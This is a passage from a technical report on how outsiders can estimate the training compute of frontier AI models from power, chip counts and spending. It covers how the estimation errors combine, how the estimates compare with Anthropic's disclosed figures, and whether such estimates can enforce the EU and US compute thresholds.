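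Readings from every chip would be far more useful, because an inspector could count the chips that are training. With Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, a site where 5% of chips were training would appear to have 7.9%, and one with 80% would appear to have 79.7%. An inspector could correct for these errors if they were evenly spread, but they probably aren't, because a classifier that mislabels one inference service as training is likely to mislabel every chip running it.

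Neither method identifies the model. Two consecutive training runs could look like one long run, although the rhythm of the power draw might change between them, since the length of a step depends on the model, the batch size and the hardware. One run could also look like two. When Meta doubled the number of chips training Llama 3.1 405B and kept the same batch size, each step must have become almost twice as fast, and an inspector could have mistaken this for the start of a new run.

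Even if the inspector gets the duration and the share right, the number of operations remains unknown because utilization and number format are still missing. The inspector can't work it out from average power either, because the energy used per operation varies. On an A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules per operation, with a twofold range within 16-bit work alone. Baker and colleagues list predicting a workload's best achievable utilization and its power signature as an open research problem.

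Combined with a developer's records, however, the rhythm could provide a check on the operation count. If each cycle is one training step, then

$$C = 6N \times \text{tokens per step} \times \text{number of steps}$$

The inspector would count the training steps from the power meter, and the developer would declare the model's size and the batch size. At 16 million tokens per step, Llama 3.1 405B's 15.6 trillion tokens take about 975,000 steps, which gives the usual estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If a developer declared half as many tokens with the same batch size, the inspector would count twice as many steps as the declaration implied. Nobody has tested such a check at a real facility, and it would still depend on the developer reporting both values correctly.

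## How the errors combine

Estimating the compute used for one model from a site's power takes at least five uncertain steps. The errors partly cancel, so the total error is smaller than if every step were wrong in the same direction. Most of the total error usually comes from one or two steps.

### Errors as factors

Every step multiplies or divides, so it makes sense to express its error as a factor too. A run share of 25% to 100% is 50%, times or divided by 2. Britton, Al Hassan and Ring, in *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a guide by two NASA engineers and a contractor, call this number the error factor. For a 90% interval, it is

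$$k = \sqrt{\frac{\text{top of the interval}}{\text{bottom of the interval}}}$$

An error factor of 1 means certainty.

Logarithms turn a product into a sum, and when independent errors add up, their squares add. The total factor therefore follows from

$$\ln k_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{(\ln k_1)^2 + (\ln k_2)^2 + \dots + (\ln k_n)^2}$$

Two independent errors of a factor of 2 combine to a factor of about 2.7, not 4, because the errors often go in opposite directions. The calculation adds the squares of the errors' logarithms, so the largest error dominates. For example, errors of a factor of 2 and a factor of 1.2 combine to a factor of 2.05.

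The international guide to measurement uncertainty, JCGM (2008), gives a similar rule for small percentage errors. The logarithmic version also works for large errors, and it is exact if each input follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. In that case, a desk calculator is enough for the calculation, as Slob (1994) points out in *Uncertainty Analysis in Multiplicative Models*. The usual alternative is a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws random values for every input.

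The two methods can agree closely, as they do in Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind. The 90% intervals for the chips Google owns, the fraction in operation and DeepMind's share correspond to factors of 1.17, 1.27 and 1.45, which combine to 1.59. Epoch AI's simulation also gives 1.59.

### A 200-megawatt site

Suppose an outsider knows that a site has a capacity of 200 megawatts and contains only H100s. With a PUE of 1.25, 160 megawatts reach the computing equipment. At 1,453 watts per chip, that is enough for about 110,000 chips. If one model trained in BF16 for 85 days on half of them, at 35% utilization, its training compute was

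$$110{,}000 \times (989 \times 10^{12}) \times (85 \times 86{,}400) \times 0.35 \times 0.50 \approx 1.4 \times 10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The ranges in this table are illustrative, though they roughly follow the evidence on each step. The last column gives each input's share of the variance, which is its squared logarithm divided by the sum of all five squared logarithms.

| Input | Middle value | 90% range | Factor | Share of variance |
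|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run share | 50% | 25% to 100% | 2 | 51% |
| Utilization | 35% | 20% to 60% | 1.73 | 32% |
| Duration | 85 days | 60 to 120 days | 1.41 | 13% |
| IT power per chip | 1,453 W | 1,250 to 1,690 W | 1.16 | 2% |
| PUE | 1.25 | 1.1 to 1.4 | 1.13 | 2% |

The total factor is about 2.6, so the 90% interval runs from about 5 × 10^25 to 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP. If all five inputs were at the same end of their ranges, the estimate would be off by a factor of 6.4. However, the chance that five independent inputs all lie above the top of their ranges is about 1 in 3 million.

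Treating the factors as plain percentage errors of 100%, 73%, 41%, 16% and 13% and taking the square root of the sum of their squares gives a combined error of plus or minus 132%. That interval starts below zero, which is impossible for training compute.

PUE matters little because only the part above 1 is uncertain. Epoch AI notes that air-cooled and water-cooled chillers can differ in efficiency by up to a factor of 2. But even if all the non-computing overhead doubled, PUE would rise only from 1.25 to 1.5, and the estimated number of chips would fall by a sixth.

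The ranking of the errors depends on the ranges assumed for them. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the carbon emissions from training AI models, ranks the errors in an estimate that also multiplies several quantities together. It assumes errors of 30% in the number of operations, 20% in the hardware's efficiency and 10% in the emissions from electricity. In its simulation, these account for about 66%, 27% and 7% of the variance. Squaring the three assumed errors and dividing each square by their sum gives 64%, 29% and 7%, so the result mostly restates the assumptions.

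The same is true of the 200-megawatt example. At a new site whose owner had announced one big training run, a run share of 70% to 100% might be more reasonable. Utilization would then account for 62% of the variance, and the total factor would fall to 2.0.

### What better information buys

The next table shows how the interval shrinks as the outsider learns more, assuming the middle values stay the same. New information could also change those values. For example, if the run share turned out to be 25%, the middle estimate would drop to 7 × 10^25 FLOP.

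| What the outsider learns | Total factor | 90% interval (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 2.6 | 5.3 × 10^25 to 3.7 × 10^26 |
| Exact number of chips | 2.6 | 5.4 × 10^25 to 3.6 × 10^26 |
| Exact duration | 2.5 | 5.7 × 10^25 to 3.5 × 10^26 |
| Utilization to within 10% | 2.2 | 6.3 × 10^25 to 3.1 × 10^26 |
| Exact run share | 2.0 | 7.1 × 10^25 to 2.7 × 10^26 |
| Run share, and utilization to within 10% | 1.5 | 9.3 × 10^25 to 2.1 × 10^26 |
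| Run share, duration, and utilization to within 10% | 1.24 | 1.1 × 10^26 to 1.7 × 10^26 |

A perfect chip count barely improves the estimate while the other errors remain. But once the outsider knows how the site used its chips, error in converting power to chips accounts for 80% of the remaining variance, and a chip count becomes the most useful additional information.

Some error would remain even with complete records. Erben and colleagues say that driver settings, how software compiles a program and the chips' instruction sets can all affect the final count, so they suggest that rules for reporting compute could allow a margin of error.

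### Starting from chips or dollars

An outsider who starts from a sales record or a company statement about one site doesn't need to estimate PUE or the power per chip, but as the table shows, this barely reduces the combined error.

Estimates that start from a whole company's chips are usually less certain, because the share used for the training run could be almost anything. A range of 5% to 80% is a factor of 4 either side of 20%. The following table combines this factor with the width of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for computing capacity at the end of 2025 and the same ranges for utilization and duration as before.

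| Developer | Factor for capacity alone | Factor for one model's training compute |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 1.16 | 4.7 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 4.7 |
| Anthropic | 1.43 | 4.8 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.59 | 4.9 |
| Meta's AI laboratory | 1.65 | 5.0 |

Epoch AI knows xAI's capacity far better than Meta's, largely because SpaceX has published details of the Colossus sites. But an estimate of one model's compute would be only slightly more reliable for xAI than for Meta.

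A single factor also doesn't show that some intervals are lopsided. xAI's interval runs from 8% below the middle value to 24% above it, because Epoch AI is unsure whether part of a second group of chips at Colossus 2 was already running.

Dollar figures vary more in what can be estimated from them. A yearly cloud bill gives an estimate of capacity roughly as good as one from power, but estimating a training run's compute from that capacity adds all the uncertainty about utilization, duration and the run's share of the capacity.

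A bill for one training run is much better evidence, because dividing it by the price per chip-hour gives the model's chip-hours without an estimate of the duration or the run share. If the chip type is known, only the price and the utilization are uncertain, and the total error is a factor of about 1.8. That is smaller than the error when the exact number of chips at a site is known. But if the price could be off by a factor of 3, as an ordinary price was for Google's contract with SpaceX, the total error rises to a factor of 3.4.

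### The limits of the run share

A bell curve on a logarithmic scale has no upper limit, so in the example it gives a 5% chance that the run uses more than 100% of the site, which is impossible. Epoch AI deals with similar problems by cutting off impossible or implausible values. For example, its model keeps the share of Anthropic's power that goes to Trainium2 chips between 10% and 90%.

Capping the run's share of the site at 100% lowers the top of the example's interval only from 3.7 × 10^26 to about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is still above the 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP that the whole site would perform at the middle values, because utilization and duration could also be above their middle values.

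The lower end is a bigger problem because the curve never reaches zero, but a site that only serves users has a run share of exactly zero. The interval is therefore valid only if the outsider already has good reason to think a large training run took place there.

### Number format and utilization

The example assumes 16-bit training. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers, which would double the peak speed. An outsider who doubled the peak speed and kept 35% utilization would estimate 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

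That is probably too high, because utilization tends to be lower in 8 bits, as it was in Nvidia's speed test. The speedup can be even smaller than in that test. In *MoE Parallel Folding* (2025), switching the model Mixtral 8x22B from BF16 to FP8 on 128 H100s raised each chip's speed by only 30%, to 632 trillion FLOP/s.

Meta reports that it pre-trained its Llama 4 Behemoth model in FP8 on about 32,000 chips, at 390 trillion FLOP/s per chip. Epoch AI identifies the chips as H100s, so utilization was 39% of the BF16 peak, or 20% of the FP8 peak. The run in the example would have used 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP at Behemoth's speed per chip, or 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP at the speed of the 8-bit Mixtral test.

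The simplest solution is to estimate the speed each chip achieves as one number, instead of guessing its peak and utilization separately. The example's range of 20% to 60% utilization corresponds to about 200 to 590 trillion FLOP/s. Raising the top to 650 trillion would also cover the 8-bit Mixtral test and would increase the total factor only from 2.6 to 2.7.

This also avoids mistakes about what a published percentage means. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) gives the speed of its 4-bit training as a percentage of the GB200's BF16 peak. Multiplying that percentage by the chip's 4-bit peak would give four times the true speed.

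### Errors with a common cause

The rule for combining errors assumes that they are independent. If two inputs tend to be wrong together, JCGM's version for correlated inputs adds another term to the sum of squares:

$$2\,r\,\ln k_1 \ln k_2$$

Here r is the correlation between the two errors, from −1 to 1. It is positive if they tend to push the estimate in the same direction and negative if they tend to cancel.

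Run share and utilization may well be correlated. Both are likely to be high at a site built for one large pre-training run and low at a site full of small experiments. A correlation of 0.5 would raise the total factor in the example from 2.6 to 3.1. But a developer aiming for a fixed amount of compute can use fewer chips for longer, and a correlation of −0.5 between run share and duration would lower the total to 2.3. Both correlations are guesses, but they show that assuming independence can make the total too low or too high.

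Epoch AI includes some correlations in its models. For example, it assumes a correlation of 0.5 between DeepMind's share of Google's cloud computing and its share of Google's other computing. If Epoch AI has misjudged DeepMind's importance within Google, both shares are probably wrong in the same direction. Treating them as independent would have reduced the factor for DeepMind's overall share from 1.45 to about 1.35.

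Shared assumptions matter even more when an analyst adds up many estimates. JCGM gives the example of ten 1,000-ohm resistors, all calibrated against the same standard, which has an uncertainty of 0.1 ohms. When the resistors are connected in series, their total resistance has an uncertainty of 1 ohm, because any error in the standard affects all ten equally. Treating the errors as independent would wrongly give 0.32 ohms.

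An analyst might estimate the number of chips at ten 200-megawatt sites by assuming the same PUE and the same power per chip for all of them. If those two assumptions were wrong by the same amount everywhere, the total would be as uncertain as the estimate for one site, a factor of 1.21. If the errors were independent between sites, they would mostly average out, and the total would be uncertain by a factor of only 1.06.

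Errors in shared assumptions can partly cancel when companies are compared. Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic uses the mix of Nvidia chips and the IT overhead from its estimate for OpenAI. An error in either assumption would shift both estimates in the same direction, so their ratio would change less than the estimates themselves.

### Unknown chips and uncertain power

If the outsider didn't know which chips the site had, they would have to consider that it might hold GB200s instead of H100s. With GB200s, the same 160 megawatts would supply about 1.8 times the computing capacity, and the middle estimate would be 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

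Combining a factor of 1.8 with the other five gives a total of 3.1. This is somewhat pessimistic when only these two chips are possible. An outsider could choose a capacity between the two, which would be wrong by a factor of at most 1.33 and would reduce the total to about 2.7. Publishing a separate estimate for each chip may be clearer still, since the site uses one or the other.

The 200 megawatt figure could also be uncertain. If the outsider had estimated IT power from satellite images of cooling equipment, with an error factor of about 1.5, the total error factor would be 2.9.

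Confusing average power draw with capacity is a different kind of error because it always pushes the estimate in the same direction. Epoch AI says that AI data centres typically draw 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. If 200 megawatts were the metered average, the site would have a capacity of about 290 megawatts and nearly 160,000 chips, and the middle estimate would rise to 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP. JCGM advises correcting for a known bias instead of widening the interval to cover it. After the correction, the 60% to 80% range adds an uncertainty factor of only 1.15, which hardly changes the total.

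### Ranges that are too narrow

No rule for combining errors can fix input ranges that are too narrow. Britton and colleagues warn that experts tend to be overconfident. When asked for a range with a 90% chance of containing the true value, they are likely to give one whose chance is closer to 50%.

If all five ranges in the example had this flaw, the total factor would be 10.6 instead of 2.6, and the interval would run from 1.3 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. The upper end isn't credible, because a run that used the whole site for 120 days at 60% utilization would reach only 6.8 × 10^26 FLOP. The lower end is quite possible, for instance if the site mostly served users and trained a modest model.

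Epoch AI's database of models gives most kinds of uncertain estimate a much wider interval than the example's. Its best grade is for estimates that could be off by a factor of 3, and its two lower grades are for factors of 10 and 31. The example's factor of 2.6 would fit within the best grade, but the example's evidence is closer to what Epoch AI had for GPT-4. Epoch AI inferred GPT-4's hardware and training time from secondhand reports, and it gives that estimate the lowest grade.

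## Outside estimates compared with disclosed figures

Outsiders can rarely compare an estimate of training compute with the true value. Developers of open models have published enough for analysts to test the estimation methods, but developers of closed models have released only a few partial facts. The most important of these came from Anthropic in December 2026.

### Models with published details

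Erben and colleagues compared compute estimates from operation counts with those from hardware counts for models in Epoch AI's database whose developers had published the inputs to both. The two methods gave similar results. Erben and colleagues also cite Epoch AI's 2022 finding that the methods agree within a factor of 2 (the largest gap was a factor of 1.7), even when analysts have to guess some of the inputs.

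Analysts can sometimes check the inputs as well. In its guide, Epoch AI uses the layer dimensions of the first transformer, the 2017 model whose design most language models still follow, to calculate that it has 210 million parameters. The developers reported 213 million.

These results support the arithmetic, but they make outside estimates look more accurate than they are. Both counts are estimates, and nobody has an independent measurement to compare them with. An omission in the developer's own figures could lower both counts equally.

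Hardware-based estimates for Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 come within about 20% of the operation count, but they start from chip-hours that the developers published. Outsiders usually lack that figure and have to estimate the number of chips, the length of the run and the run share, which is usually the largest source of error.

The error grows quickly as developers publish less. For ImageGPT, an image generator from 2020, OpenAI disclosed that a version called iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 days of computing on a single V100 chip. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit training, with a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s, and 30% utilization:

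$$2{,}500 \times 86{,}400 \times (125 \times 10^{12}) \times 0.30 \approx 8.1 \times 10^{21}\ \text{FLOP}$$

At 50% utilization the answer would be 1.7 times as large, which is still a modest error.

Outsiders had only secondhand reports about GPT-4. Erben and colleagues repeat a report that OpenAI used about 25,000 A100s. If those chips ran for 90 days at 40% of their 16-bit peak speed, they performed about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI allows for an error of a factor of 31 in its own GPT-4 estimate. Applying the same margin here gives a range of 8 × 10^23 to 7 × 10^26 FLOP, so the model could be below the EU's threshold or above California's.

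### What Anthropic has disclosed

In early 2025, Anthropic contacted a writer who had written an article about its new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The company said that the model "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note that Willison (2025) reproduced.

The disclosed cost provides a check on the disclosed compute. If "a few tens of millions" means $20 to $50 million, and an H100 cost $2 an hour, the money paid for 10 to 25 million chip-hours. At 40% utilization in BF16, those chip-hours would yield 1.4 × 10^25 to 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Even $50 million at $1.50 an hour, with each chip performing 650 trillion FLOP/s in 8-bit training, would yield only 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The two statements are therefore consistent, although both came from the same company.

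Anthropic's second disclosure, on 4 December 2026, covered many more models. Kaplan published the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models since 2023. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan also wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many used considerably less.

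According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, made the same point on social media and added that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. McCandlish also clarified that the totals include post-training, which covers reinforcement learning. A figure for pre-training alone could leave out half of the compute or more.

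It is less clear whether the totals include the compute used to generate synthetic data. Kaplan says experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning still need huge amounts of compute, but McCandlish's clarification covers only reinforcement learning. If Anthropic left out the compute for synthetic data, some models could have a higher total under the AI Act, which counts it.

The word "most" also leaves room for large exceptions. Small models count as much as large ones here, and Anthropic released several small ones in 2026. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on LessWrong, wrote in a reply to backslashN that the Mythos and Fable models, Anthropic's largest, could all be above 10^26 FLOP. He thinks Opus 5.5 is probably above that level too, while Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are probably below it and Opus 5.0 may be. The analysis *over eight months of progress in two* lists more training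 compute as a likely reason for Mythos Preview's jump in ability, although Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research.

The statement also doesn't cover models that Anthropic hasn't released. Kaplan's charts include three of them, from August, September and November 2026, and the November model is the strongest that Anthropic uses internally. All three have a lower loss than Opus 5.5, which suggests more compute, better methods or both.

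Anthropic's two disclosures are weak evidence of how accurate outside estimates usually are. Both came from one company, both corrected guesses that were too high, and neither gave a total. A company may have less reason to correct guesses that are too low. Anthropic also had a policy argument to make, since it wants regulators to rely less on compute as a measure of ability. But since June 2026 it has called for a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers, so it is very unlikely to have published the figure to escape regulation.

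### A guess that was probably too high

Nesov guessed that Anthropic used 3 × 10^26 FLOP, at 8-bit precision, to pre-train the Opus 4 models. If Anthropic's statement about "most" of its models covers those released in 2026, the guess was too high by at least a factor of 3, and by more once post-training is included.

In *model size scaling in 2023 2031*, Nesov argued that developers have little reason to keep their biggest models much smaller than their hardware can serve at a reasonable cost and speed. Nesov also estimated the size of Opus from the cost of serving customers. The price of a token and an assumed profit margin give the cost of producing it. That cost rises with the number of active parameters and falls as utilization improves, so an analyst can work out the model's size by assuming a utilization.

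Getting from size to training compute takes one more assumption, the number of training tokens per active parameter. If that ratio is r, then D = rN, and the usual formula becomes

$$C = 6N \times rN = 6rN^2$$

Because N is squared, a model half the size needs only a quarter of the compute. Nesov first considered correcting the guess in this way alone. But a smaller model is also cheaper to run, and matching the same serving cost would have required a utilization of around 30%, well below the 60% to 70% that Nesov had assumed. Nesov therefore spread the correction over several inputs:

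| Assumption about the Opus 4 models | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number format in training | 8-bit | BF16 |
| Utilization when serving customers | 60% to 70% | About 40% |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Size of the training cluster | 50,000 H100s | 25,000 H100s |
| Pre-training compute from the formula | 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP |

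The cluster sizes fit these totals. At 40% utilization, 50,000 H100s would take 89 days to perform 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP in 8 bits, and 25,000 would take 85 days to perform 7.3 × 10^25 in BF16. The second total is about a quarter of the first because the cluster has half as many chips and each chip runs about half as fast in BF16. So even someone who knew the cluster had 25,000 chips would have overestimated the compute by a factor of 2 if they had assumed efficient 8-bit training.

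Nesov had assumed 8-bit training partly because Nvidia designed its Rubin chips to run 4.4 times as fast in 8 bits as in BF16, whereas the ratio for earlier chips is only two. The design suggests that Nvidia expects its customers to train in 8 bits, but it doesn't show which format Anthropic used on older hardware. The disclosure doesn't settle the question either, because it gives the number of operations but not their format. Epoch AI still believes that most frontier runs use 8-bit numbers.

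Nesov chose the new values to fit under Anthropic's limit, so the fit is not evidence that they are right. Many other combinations of values would also fit. A model with 325 billion active parameters, trained on 120 tokens per parameter, would need 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP, almost the same amount.

The revised guess may still be too high. It leaves at most 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP for post-training, or 37% of pre-training. That would be enough if Anthropic's reinforcement learning used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training, as DeepSeek's did for R1-Zero. If post-training took as much compute as pre-training, the total would be 1.5 × 10^26, above the limit.

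### Capacity and run share

Anthropic's disclosure doesn't show that outsiders had overestimated its chip count. Epoch AI estimated that count at 1.19 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025. Running for 90 days at 40% utilization in BF16, those chips would perform 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP would take 2.7% of that, or between 1.9% and 3.9% across Epoch AI's 90% interval.

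An outsider who assumed that one model got 25% of the fleet would have estimated 9 × 10^26 FLOP, nine times the limit. If the whole error came from overestimating capacity, Anthropic would have had only about 130,000 H100-equivalents, but its Indiana campus alone had about 470,000. The 25% share must therefore be too high for any model below the limit that trained for about 90 days on that fleet.

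The gap between a company's computing capacity and what a single training run uses has probably widened since. By You's estimate, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure was close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. A run of 10^26 FLOP in BF16 takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40% utilization. Even at $4.50 an hour, the price implied by Google's contract with SpaceX, that run costs about $316 million, or roughly 3% of Anthropic's spending that quarter.

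Estimates of capacity have a better record. Some closely matched Nvidia's sales totals, and OpenAI's power and spending figures closely matched each other. Epoch AI badly overestimated the number of Trainium2 chips, but the error became clear within a month, when Amazon disclosed its figure. Outsiders may never learn that they overestimated the share of capacity used for a training run.

### Estimating compute from a model's abilities

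Epoch AI has estimated training compute from benchmark scores, which outsiders can measure even when they know almost nothing about a model's hardware or design. It collects scores for models whose compute is known and fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark. It then uses the curves to estimate the compute that would produce a closed model's scores, and combines these estimates with whatever it knows about the developer's hardware. To test the curves, it leaves out some of the scores and checks that the estimates remain reasonable.

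Estimating a closed model's training compute from its abilities works only if its developer turns compute into ability about as efficiently as the developers in the comparison group. Epoch AI therefore compared leading 2024 models only with models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. The estimate will still be too high if the closed developer has better methods than anyone who publishes. Nesov guesses that new methods made each operation of Anthropic's pre-training about three times as productive in 2026. If that is right, estimates based on older models' ratio of ability to compute would be about three times too high.

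Reinforcement learning creates a larger problem, as figures for OpenAI's models illustrate. 机器之心 reports their pretraining losses together with their scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal index of results on many benchmarks:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Estimates based on hardware and on the history of the models indicate that GPT-4.5 used more compute than o3, although estimates based on the scores would indicate the reverse. Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-4.5's chips and training time imply between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP, at 40% utilization in BF16. Its ranges for GPT-4o and for o3's extra training imply at most 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP for o3.

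The losses offer some support for Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch AI presumed that o1 and o3 started from GPT-4o, and all three have nearly identical losses. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, as one would expect from a much larger pre-training run. But better methods can also lower the loss, so one can't tell from these figures whether GPT-4.5 used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP or several times as much. The figures also don't test Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5's final run took less compute than GPT-4.5's.

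### The reaction to Anthropic's figures

On LessWrong, backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on verifying compute. If the strongest models need less compute than the agreements' drafters assumed, monitors have to watch smaller clusters. Another commenter argued that secret projects would be easier than Plan A had assumed, so a pause in development couldn't last as long.

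Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and newer methods make compute three times as productive, a developer would still need about 10^26 FLOP to match it. The training figure for Fable 5.0 and the threefold gain are both guesses, and further improvements in methods would lower the requirement again.

Kaplan went further than either, suggesting that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier with no single run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it put no limit on the pace of its research. This doesn't mean that Anthropic plans to keep its own runs that small. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that it would delay pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Nesov, who had previously forecast 6 × 10^27 FLOP in 8-bit numbers for that run, now expects it to take about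 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in BF16. The outside evaluators Anthropic plans to admit could check that forecast, even if the public only gets another upper limit.

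## Whether the estimates are precise enough to enforce thresholds

A developer that crosses a compute threshold in EU, California or New York law takes on duties, such as notifying a regulator and assessing the model's risks, and breaks the law only if it neglects them. The accuracy an outside estimate needs therefore depends on how the authority uses it.

### What the laws require

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer whose general-purpose model takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) ask developers to estimate the total before the main pre-training run begins, since developers allocate computing in advance. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method.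 A developer may argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, but it has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand documents, get access to models for testing, order corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, so EU enforcement has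 begun with records and witnesses.

The Commission's method for counting FLOP is still provisional. The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025) reports that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested technical standards for general-purpose models. The guidelines partly fill the gap, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that they aren't legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. A company that disputed its total could end up arguing about the counting rules in court.

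California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, set a threshold of 10^26 operations. California counts both integer and floating-point operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A 2023 federal order used the same threshold, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### What the EU counts

The guidelines use two definitions of training compute. The one for the lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, counts only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. For the 10^25 threshold, developers should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's abilities.

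The legal total includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, unless the data are public, and it counts samples that the developer discarded. If the model generating the data is as big as the one being trained, with N parameters, generating a token takes 2N operations and training on it takes 6N. A developer that keeps one token in ten uses 20N operations on generation for every 6N on training, so the legal total is more than four times the training compute alone. Erben and colleagues would have preferred to exclude synthetic data, partly because the same text can train many models and because the share that developers discard varies so much.

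Developers can also leave out of the legal total the computing used to test the finished model, run failed experiments, train a larger model that the new one imitates, train the models that score the new one's attempts in reinforcement learning, and repeat calculations to save memory. A power meter at the training site would register any of this work that ran there, so even a perfect physical measurement would differ from the legal total.

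The guidelines also treat everything a developer does to a model after the main pre-training run as part of the same model. If OpenAI built o1 and o3 on GPT-4o, as Epoch AI presumes, all three would count as one model. Developers have to keep tracking a model's total compute after release, so an update could push it over the threshold without a new pre-training run that an outsider might notice.

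Under a different rule, another company that modifies the model becomes responsible for the modified version if the modification takes more than a third as much compute as the original training. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. An outsider applying the one-third rule would have to estimate both amounts of compute. If each estimate could be off by a factor of 2.6, their ratio could be off by a factor of 3.9, and a modification that took exactly a third of the original compute could seem to have taken anything from 9% to 130% of it.

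Developers may count operations from the hardware or from the model's design, or use any other method they judge accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, and operations in all number formats count equally. A developer could therefore report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith for a model whose true total was 1.04 × 10^25, just over the 10^25 threshold. An outsider comes close to this accuracy only with a good chip count and the developer's own records of run share, duration and utilization. Together, these reduce the error in the 200-megawatt example to a factor of 1.24.

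### The 200-megawatt site and the two lines

Without those records, the estimate for the 200-megawatt site was 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, times or divided by 2.6. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the run crossed a given line is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{1.645 \times \ln(M/L)}{\ln k}\right)$$

where M is the middle estimate, L is the line, k is the error factor and Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. The 1.645 is there because a 90% interval reaches that many standard deviations to either side.

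The estimate gives about a 72% chance that the run exceeded California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The middle estimate is 4.5 standard deviations above the EU's threshold of 10^25, which implies a chance of only a few in a million that the run stayed below it. That chance is too small to believe, because the calculation assumes that a large run happened and that the input ranges are right. If the ranges were as overconfident as experts' ranges often are, the chance that the run exceeded the threshold would be about 97% for the EU and 59% for California. The conclusion that the run exceeded 10^25 therefore holds even if the estimate is much less precise, but even the original ranges give little better than a guess about 10^26.

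The 72% might also be too high because small training runs are more common than big ones, and the input ranges may not reflect that. If they don't, and each doubling of compute halves the number of runs, the chance that the run used more than 10^26 drops to 49%.

How far an estimate has to be from a line to settle the matter depends on its error factor:

| What the outsider knows | Error factor | Distance from the line for 90% confidence | For 99% confidence |
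|---|---|---|---|
| The company's total capacity | 4.7 | 3.3 times | 8.9 times |
| The site's power and chip type | 2.6 | 2.1 times | 3.9 times |
| Also the run share, and utilization to within 10% | 1.5 | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |
| Also the duration | 1.24 | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |

An outsider who knows only the company's computing capacity can't tell with 99% confidence whether a model is above or below 10^26 FLOP if the middle estimate is between 1.1 × 10^25 and 8.9 × 10^26 FLOP. That range runs from just above the EU's threshold of 10^25 to about nine times California's threshold of 10^26.

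The site-level estimate does better with some models whose training compute is known. If it were centred on the true value, it would put DeepSeek-V3 below 10^25 with 97% confidence. It would put Llama 3.1 405B above 10^25 with 99% confidence and below 10^26 with 95% confidence.

Physical evidence comes too late for the EU's notification, however. At the middle values, the run in the example passes 10^25 FLOP six days after it starts and 10^26 after 61 days. The Commission wants a developer that expects to cross the 10^25 threshold to notify it before training starts, when the site hasn't yet used any electricity for the run.

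### Missed runs and false accusations

An authority has to decide how sure it wants to be before it acts. Suppose it can estimate any run's compute to within a factor of 2.6, and acts when the estimate implies at least a chosen probability that the run crossed 10^26 FLOP. The table shows how the probability that it acts depends on how much compute the run actually used.

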